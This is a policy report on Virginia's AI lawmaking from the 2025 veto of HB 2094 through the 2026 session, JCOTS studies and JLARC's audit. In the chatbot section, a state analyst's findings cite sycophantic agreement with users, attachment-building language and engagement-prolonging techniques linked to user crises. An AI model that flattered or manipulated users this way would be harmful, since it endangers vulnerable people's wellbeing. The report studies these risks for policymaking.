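The legislature returned on April 2 to consider the governor's vetoes and amendments. An override needed a two-thirds vote in both chambers. If the same 98 delegates had voted as they did on February 20, supporters would have had 52 of the 66 votes they needed. In the Senate, they would have had 21 of the 27 they needed. Plural Policy's history shows that the House sustained the veto that day but gives no tally, so there was probably no roll-call vote on an override.

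The consumer groups' opposition mattered less than it might seem because overriding the veto required a two-thirds vote. Kara Williams of EPIC told Andrews that her group was "pleased to see it vetoed" because of the bill's loopholes. If EPIC had instead campaigned for an override, it would have had to win over another 14 delegates and six senators.

### Where the $30 million figure came from

Two law firm articles about the veto, both published by the National Law Review on March 28, 2025, say that complying with HB 2094 would have cost AI developers "nearly $30 million". The longer one attributes the figure to unnamed "industry analysts". The other, *Virginia’s Governor Vetos AI Bill* (2025), gives no source and places the figure in the middle of its summary of Youngkin's veto message, so a reader could easily take it for his own. The veto message contains no cost figure.

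The closest published estimate is nearly ten times as large. A February 2025 economic analysis by the Chamber of Progress put the cost at $290 million, according to CIO Dive. Kovacevich used the same number in his article and said that each update to a model would add to it. The smaller figure may be the result of a misplaced decimal point, since a tenth of $290 million is $29 million, or "nearly $30 million". Or it may cover only developers, whereas Kovacevich was counting all of Virginia's "AI stakeholders". Neither law firm's article shows how the analysts reached their number, and neither Kovacevich nor CIO Dive explained how the larger one was calculated.

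Kovacevich valued Virginia's AI sector at $1.71 billion. A cost of $290 million would be about 17% of that, which would support his warning of serious damage, but $30 million would be less than 2%.

The Virginia Institute for Public Policy (2025), another opponent, instead estimated costs for individual companies. It said small businesses could pay between $10,000 and $500,000 a year and large corporations more than $10 million. The small-business range is too wide to give an employer much idea of what to expect. The state's estimate, from the Virginia Department of Planning and Budget, covered only the attorney general's staff. None of the industry figures came with a method, so the cost to companies remains unknown.

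### What the governor's orders covered

Youngkin's alternative began with Executive Order 30, which he signed in January 2024, according to StateScoop's *Virginia Governor Youngkin vetoes AI discrimination bill*. The order required VITA to write AI standards for all executive-branch agencies, and VITA published them that June. An agency that wants to buy or use an AI system must follow the standards, which include protections against bias and invasions of privacy.

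These rules apply to private companies only as suppliers to the state. If a vendor sells the same résumé-screening software to a state agency and a supermarket chain, the software has to meet VITA's requirements on transparency, risk and data protection only for the agency's purchase. The order places no duties on the supermarket itself, or on banks, landlords or private hospitals.

Executive Order 30 also created an AI Task Force of business and technology nonprofit executives, former public servants and academics. Its job was to develop further "guardrails" and give the administration continuing advice, and it could not impose duties on companies. The task force issued a strategy report in January 2026, the month Youngkin left office. Youngkin also issued an order in 2025 on using AI to review the state's regulations, but it did not regulate companies' use of AI.

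HB 2094 would therefore have filled a gap that none of these measures addressed. An executive policy is also easier to change than a statute, because each new governor can set a different one. Youngkin's successor, Abigail Spanberger, was much more critical of the industry. Her *Executive Order 22 (2026)* created a "rapid-response" AI Task Force to deal with risks that she blamed on AI companies.

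### The other AI bills

The public-sector bill, HB 2046, would have put rules for high-risk AI in government into law, so that a later governor could not simply withdraw them. Its main requirements would have taken effect in July 2027. It also would have required the state's chief information officer to set up a work group on whether local governments could comply, which followed the concession Aird had made to the counties in October 2024.

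The House passed HB 2046 on the same day and by the same 51–47 vote as HB 2094, as Plural Policy's *HB 2046* (2025) shows. Two Senate committees then approved it unanimously, technology by 15–0 and finance by 14–0. But the full Senate postponed its vote each day from February 17 to 20, and the bill died on February 22 without one. The bill's history doesn't include a reason. As a result, the governor received HB 2094, which the Commission had endorsed only in concept, but not HB 2046, the high-risk AI bill it had fully endorsed.

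Maldonado had more success with HB 2124, on synthetic digital content (material that AI has created or altered), which Youngkin signed on the day he vetoed HB 2094. It covered the same subject as HB 697, the fraud and defamation bill that the Commission had reviewed in 2024. Under the bill, the law on defamation, slander and libel extends to synthetic content, using such content to commit fraud is a Class 1 misdemeanor, and a person depicted in the content can sue. The bill also required the attorney general to set up a work group on how well current law deals with such content.

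HB 1642 covered AI in criminal justice, including parole decisions, which HB 2094 listed but did not regulate when a government body made them. The enrolled bill required the judge or other responsible official to make decisions on matters such as bail, sentencing, probation or parole, and an AI tool's recommendation could not be the sole basis for them. It also allowed people to challenge the use of such a tool as far as the law permitted.

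Youngkin returned HB 1642 with amendments. They would have kept the requirement that a person decide the case, in clearer wording, but removed the provision confirming any right a defendant had to contest the software's advice.

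## Virginia's AI lawmaking after the veto

After the veto, the Commission turned to narrower subjects, and in late 2025 it endorsed proposals on labeling AI content and on AI in health care. Eight days after the Commission's last meeting of the year, President Donald Trump threatened to withhold broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. Democrats now held both the legislature and the governorship, but legislators still shelved most of their AI bills in 2026, and two of the measures they passed required more studies.

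### Narrower subjects in 2025

The Commission met on May 7, 2025, six weeks after the veto, to choose its subjects for the year. Legislators had sent it ten bills from the 2025 session. Staff grouped the eligible ones into four topics and had time to study three, according to the JCOTS (2025) annual report. Members chose the labeling of AI content, rental-pricing algorithms and the organization of the attorney general's office. Staff also wrote shorter papers on chatbots and AI training data, and a study of AI in health care.

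The labeling study dealt with *provenance*, records of where a picture, video or other content came from and how it has changed. A news photographer's camera might attach a record to each photo showing when she took it and whether anyone has edited it since. That record is of little use if a social media site removes it when she uploads the photo, so Navya Annapareddy, a fellow at the Commission, recommended that platforms keep any provenance data that content already has. She also advised the state to focus on labeling trusted content and not to require a particular technical standard. The Commission endorsed her recommendations on October 8 and planned a bill consistent with HB 2121 and SB 1417, the House and Senate versions of a 2025 labeling bill.

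Another fellow, Kenn Dela Cruz, studied algorithms that set rents. The US Department of Justice had sued RealPage, which makes such software. Dela Cruz advised legislators to consider his recommendations only after that case and others had ended.

Kira Allmann, the Commission's policy analyst, wrote the papers on chatbots and training data to inform members, who did not vote on them. The chatbot paper, JCOTS's *Snapshot* (2025), ends with questions for policymakers. The training-data paper covers copyright, consent and harmful content, and suggests telling people how companies might use their data to train AI.

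Her health care study led to more action. She found that many providers were interested in using generative AI to reduce clinician burnout, and she recommended laws on transparency and disclosure. On November 5, the Commission endorsed all seven of her legislative recommendations. She had also proposed a "roadmap" for regulating AI through repeated rounds of consultation and review. In December, members chose it as their one full study for 2026.

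The last of the three chosen topics was the attorney general's office, which alone would have enforced HB 2094. Jodi Kuhn, the Commission's executive director, found that the office had no section for emerging technology and that three parts of the office shared the work. The Commission endorsed a budget amendment for a dedicated section with its own attorneys and support staff.

Over the year, members voted on 18 recommendations and endorsed 10 as bills and one as a budget amendment. JCOTS gives no breakdown, but the individual votes add up to these totals if the labeling advice counts as three recommendations. The other seven recommendations endorsed as bills were on health care. Members declined to endorse six recommendations on broadband and one on cryptocurrency kiosks. On this count, every recommendation the Commission endorsed as a bill was about AI.

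The annual report's summary says the Commission met five times in 2025, but the report describes meetings on six dates. The mistake probably arose because the report labels both the October 8 and November 5 meetings as the fourth.

### The threat to broadband funding

Trump signed his executive order on December 11, 2025. He told the US attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered unconstitutional or in conflict with federal rules. States with onerous AI laws were also to lose some of their funding from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays for internet connections.

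The threat applied to "non-deployment funds", the part of a state's grant left after it has paid for those connections. Cardinal News (2026) reported that Virginia could have more than $800 million of this money for purposes such as extending cellular service to areas without it. VPM News' *Most artificial intelligence legislation in Virginia was tabled until 2027* (2026) reported that the state's whole allocation was close to $1.5 billion, so more than half of it was at risk.

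Delegate Hayes, the Commission's chair, also chaired the House committee that handled most of the AI bills. He set three tests for them. A bill could not conflict with the state's consumer data protection law, have a significant cost the budget did not cover, or endanger the broadband money. "It's not always the greatest thing to be first," he told VPM News. His own AI-related bills, including one to limit concert ticket resales, failed the tests too.

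Several legislators doubted that the order was legal or would cost Virginia money. Delegate Maldonado questioned whether it was constitutional. US Senator Mark Warner, who had helped write the law that created BEAD, called the threat a "gross overreach of federal power". State Senator Saddam Salim told Cardinal News that his colleagues were using the order as a "smoke screen" for moving slowly. He did not believe his bill would have affected the funds, and said the state attorney general could have sued if it had.

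Maldonado had expected her chatbot bill to be safe because the order made an exception for child safety. She then learned that the White House had warned Republican-led Utah about an AI bill that also focused on child safety. The warning made the risk harder to dismiss, although it did not mean that a state would lose the money.

By the end of July 2026, 16 states had passed laws on chatbots despite the order, according to JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), so Virginia's legislators could have acted too. Hayes favored delay partly because of broadband, but he also thought many of the bills were premature and not "sound structurally in terms of technology". Governor Spanberger's office did not press for quick passage either. A spokesperson said it was working with patrons to take account of federal actions and of her aim to make Virginia the best state for business.

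### What happened to the 2026 bills

Neither Cardinal News nor VPM News mentioned a new version of HB 2094 in its account of the session. The AI bills they described mostly dealt with specific uses, such as therapy, insurance claims or police work. The table shows what happened to some of the main measures, including two tracked in VPAP's *HB1294* (2026) and LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Workforce Impact Act* (2026).

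| Measure | Subject | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| HB 635 | Chatbots that could encourage self-harm or violence | House committee continued it to 2027 |
| SB 796 | Minors' use of companion chatbots | Passed the Senate; House committee continued it |
| SB 586 | Health insurers' use of AI to manage claims | Passed the Senate; House committee continued it |
| SB 85 | Consumer data protection | Passed the Senate; died in the House |
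| HB 1294 | Disclosure of AI use in criminal investigations | House committee continued it to 2027 |
| HB 310 | AI's effects on the workforce | Stalled in House Appropriations |
| HJ 32 | Study of AI policies at colleges and universities | Passed unanimously |
| HB 797 / SB 384 | Study of independent checks on AI | Became law |

The Commission's own proposals appear to have fared badly. Cardinal News listed no labeling or health care law among the AI measures that passed. This is consistent with Allmann's statement to Hendrix that most, and probably all, of the session's AI bills had died or stalled because of the federal threat. Not all of them did, since the study in HB 797 and SB 384 became law, but that study placed no duties on companies.

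Salim's SB 586 had a similar aim to the Commission's health care recommendations. It would have required insurers to show how they used AI and stopped them from relying on it alone to decide claims. Hayes said on February 23 that the bill might affect the federal funds, and his committee suggested that the Commission study the subject instead.

Cardinal News also reported unanimous votes on an AI safety advisory board under VITA and on a bill to expand the Division of Consumer Counsel's work to include programs against AI fraud and abuse. None of these measures would have required a lender or employer to check its software for discrimination.

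### Outside checks on AI

The two identical bills, HB 797 and SB 384, became law on April 8, 2026 (BillTrack50, 2026). They ordered the Commission to study *independent verification organizations*, outside bodies that would check whether an AI model or application met safety standards. A company could submit its chatbot to one, much as a manufacturer sends an electrical product to a testing laboratory.

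The Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) limits the study to standards for preventing personal injury and property damage. The study does not cover discrimination, the central concern of HB 2094. A verifier applying these standards might test whether a chatbot encourages self-harm but would have no reason to test whether a hiring program rejects too many older applicants.

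The Commission had to consider:

- how serious the risks from AI used in Virginia are
- whether anyone can measure those risks reliably
- what safeguards existing standards require of developers and deployers
- how evaluators currently judge whether those safeguards work
- what other states do to assess AI
- what a system of independent verification would cost

The question about measurement is probably the hardest, because a chatbot may respond differently each time and the harm may come only after weeks of conversation. If the Commission decided to recommend a framework, it also had to examine whether the state could license the verifiers and whether VITA or another agency could run the licensing.

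The Commission's report was due on November 1, 2026. The Virginia General Assembly's database entry describes what the report must cover but gives no conclusions, so it does not show whether the Commission recommended a framework.

### The chatbot study

Hayes's committee also sent the two chatbot bills, HB 635 and SB 796, to the Commission. Senator Tara Durant, a Republican, introduced SB 796, which originally concerned "companion" chatbots, those that companies market for friendship, romance or emotional support. A replacement text proposed in the House, the Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 796* (2026), dropped "companion" from the title. The new title also referred to "individual action", which apparently meant that individuals could sue. HB 2094 would not have allowed them to.

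In her August 2026 report on the bills, Allmann also rejected the distinction. She found that people have emotional conversations with general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT as well as with products sold as companions, and that the risks come from how a chatbot is designed and behaves. But the Family Online Safety Institute, a nonprofit, had argued in the Virginia House of Delegates' *Public Comments for 03/02/2026 Communications, Technology and Innovation* (2026) that different kinds of chatbots need different consideration.

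Allmann based her report on published research and interviews. She cited surveys in which about half of American adults and 64% of teenagers said they used chatbots, and a *New York Times* count of more than 50 psychological crises associated with them. Four design features concerned her most:

- excessive agreement with the user
- human-like language that encourages emotional attachment
- techniques that prolong conversations
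- weak mechanisms for ending a conversation

She acknowledged that little evidence shows these features cause harm across the whole population. The crises might partly reflect the kinds of people who turn to chatbots for support.

She still recommended legislation. Her main argument was a comparison with social media, where companies' voluntary promises had largely failed and a lack of public data had delayed action. The comparison is a good argument against waiting for complete evidence, but it does not show which rules would work. For instance, many chatbot bills in other states require reminders every three hours that the user is talking to a machine. Allmann told Hendrix that these reminders might do little good because many users already know they are talking to a machine, and that an interruption can upset someone during an emotional conversation.

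She took some account of this uncertainty in her recommendations. She advised legislators to reduce extreme harms for all users, regulate design features instead of content, and make companies disclose more about safety. She also advised them to protect users' privacy and choices, consult the people affected, and review any law's effects after passing it.

Allmann presented the study on August 5. The JCOTS (2026) agenda for that day listed votes on app stores and government web addresses, but not on chatbots. The chatbot vote came in October. *Virginia lawmakers hope to change the way we chat with AI bots* (Thompson, 2026) reports that lawmakers approved priorities focused on child safety, parental controls and mental health risks. The emphasis on children seems narrower than Allmann's advice, since she had also found documented harm to adults. It may be easier to defend against federal objections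 because the order has an exception for child safety.

### The governor's task force

Spanberger created her AI Task Force through Executive Order 22 on September 18, 2026. Its subjects include the loss of jobs to AI, according to *Virginia's New AI Task Force Should Address How Much Authority* (Tsipursky, 2026). Tsipursky, a behavioral scientist, wanted the task force to also consider how much an AI agent should be allowed to do before a person must approve its actions.

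A few days later, Spanberger wrote to Congress asking for federal rules to protect privacy, jobs and natural resources. She said in a press release that the country could not afford for the federal government to "abdicate its oversight responsibility" (reprinted in lowkell, 2026, *In New Letter, VA Gov. Abigail Spanberger Urges Congress to Act*). This was a stronger position than her office had taken in February, when it stressed the needs of business and the risk to broadband funding.

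Trump also wanted a national framework, but his aim was to replace what his administration called a "patchwork of conflicting state laws". The administration had published recommendations for the framework by spring 2026. Cardinal News reported at the time that no member of Congress had yet introduced a bill to enact it, although Representative Jay Obernolte was drafting one and Senator Marsha Blackburn had circulated another. Until Congress passes such a law, a state's AI legislation can still take effect, but the state risks a lawsuit or losing federal money.

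### JLARC's audit

The Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), the General Assembly's audit and evaluation agency, was studying AI at the same time. Its members ordered the work on December 16, 2025, five days after Trump signed his order. The resolution, *Artificial Intelligence in the Commonwealth* (2025), directed JLARC staff to examine how state agencies and public colleges used AI, whether their employees had the right skills, and how the state should oversee the technology. Staff also had to identify areas outside government that might need regulation. This overlapped with the Commission's roadmap study, and the resolution required JLARC to coordinate with the Commission where appropriate.

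JLARC already had doubts about VITA's oversight. In November 2025, JLARC researchers told lawmakers about gaps in the registry where agencies record their AI systems. Agencies were also increasingly frustrated with it, according to Virginia Mercury's *Virginia’s artificial intelligence registry faces transparency challenges, study shows* (2025).

JLARC presented its full study on October 13, 2026. Scott (2026), in *JLARC*, reported that the study found the state "falling short" both in using AI's benefits and in guarding against its misuse. One missed opportunity was using AI to reduce errors in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, which helps people on low incomes buy food.

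The criticism of VITA was more specific. Mirshahi (2026), in *Virginia IT agency is ‘falling short’ in AI oversight, state watchdog warns*, reported that the state had unclear rules and that JLARC found no guidance on assessing AI's risks. VITA's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Utilization Policy* (2026), dated June, has sections on outside suppliers, citizens' data and governance within agencies. But an agency that wants to use AI to screen benefit claims also needs guidance on how to judge whether the system is too risky.

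In *JLARC report*, Palmer (2026) writes that JLARC called for risk-based criteria and timely updates. Palissery had given much the same advice in the Commission's report almost two years earlier, before HB 2046 failed.

JLARC also advised the state to get more expertise, both to oversee its own AI and to write AI laws (Dickens, 2026, *Report calls for more expertise to regulate AI's use within state government*). The Commission's members had likewise endorsed Kuhn's request for two more full-time staff in December 2025, but the Commission still had only two full-time staff in total the following September. Allmann told Hendrix that most AI specialists work for private companies, and that legislatures could help by funding research and recruiting experts into government.

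### Plans for 2027

*Delegate* (Kutner, 2026) reports that Hayes said on the day of JLARC's presentation that Virginia would regulate AI in 2027. In February he had argued against being first. Several lawmakers from Southwest Virginia told Dickens they expected the General Assembly to act in the 2027 session.

Chatbot legislation is the furthest advanced. Legislators can draw on two bills from 2026, Allmann's recommendations, and the priorities approved in October. JLARC's findings could lead to a second set of bills on the state's own use of AI. These might attract less federal opposition because they would regulate agencies, not AI companies. But new staff and risk assessments would cost money, so the bills would face Hayes's budget test.
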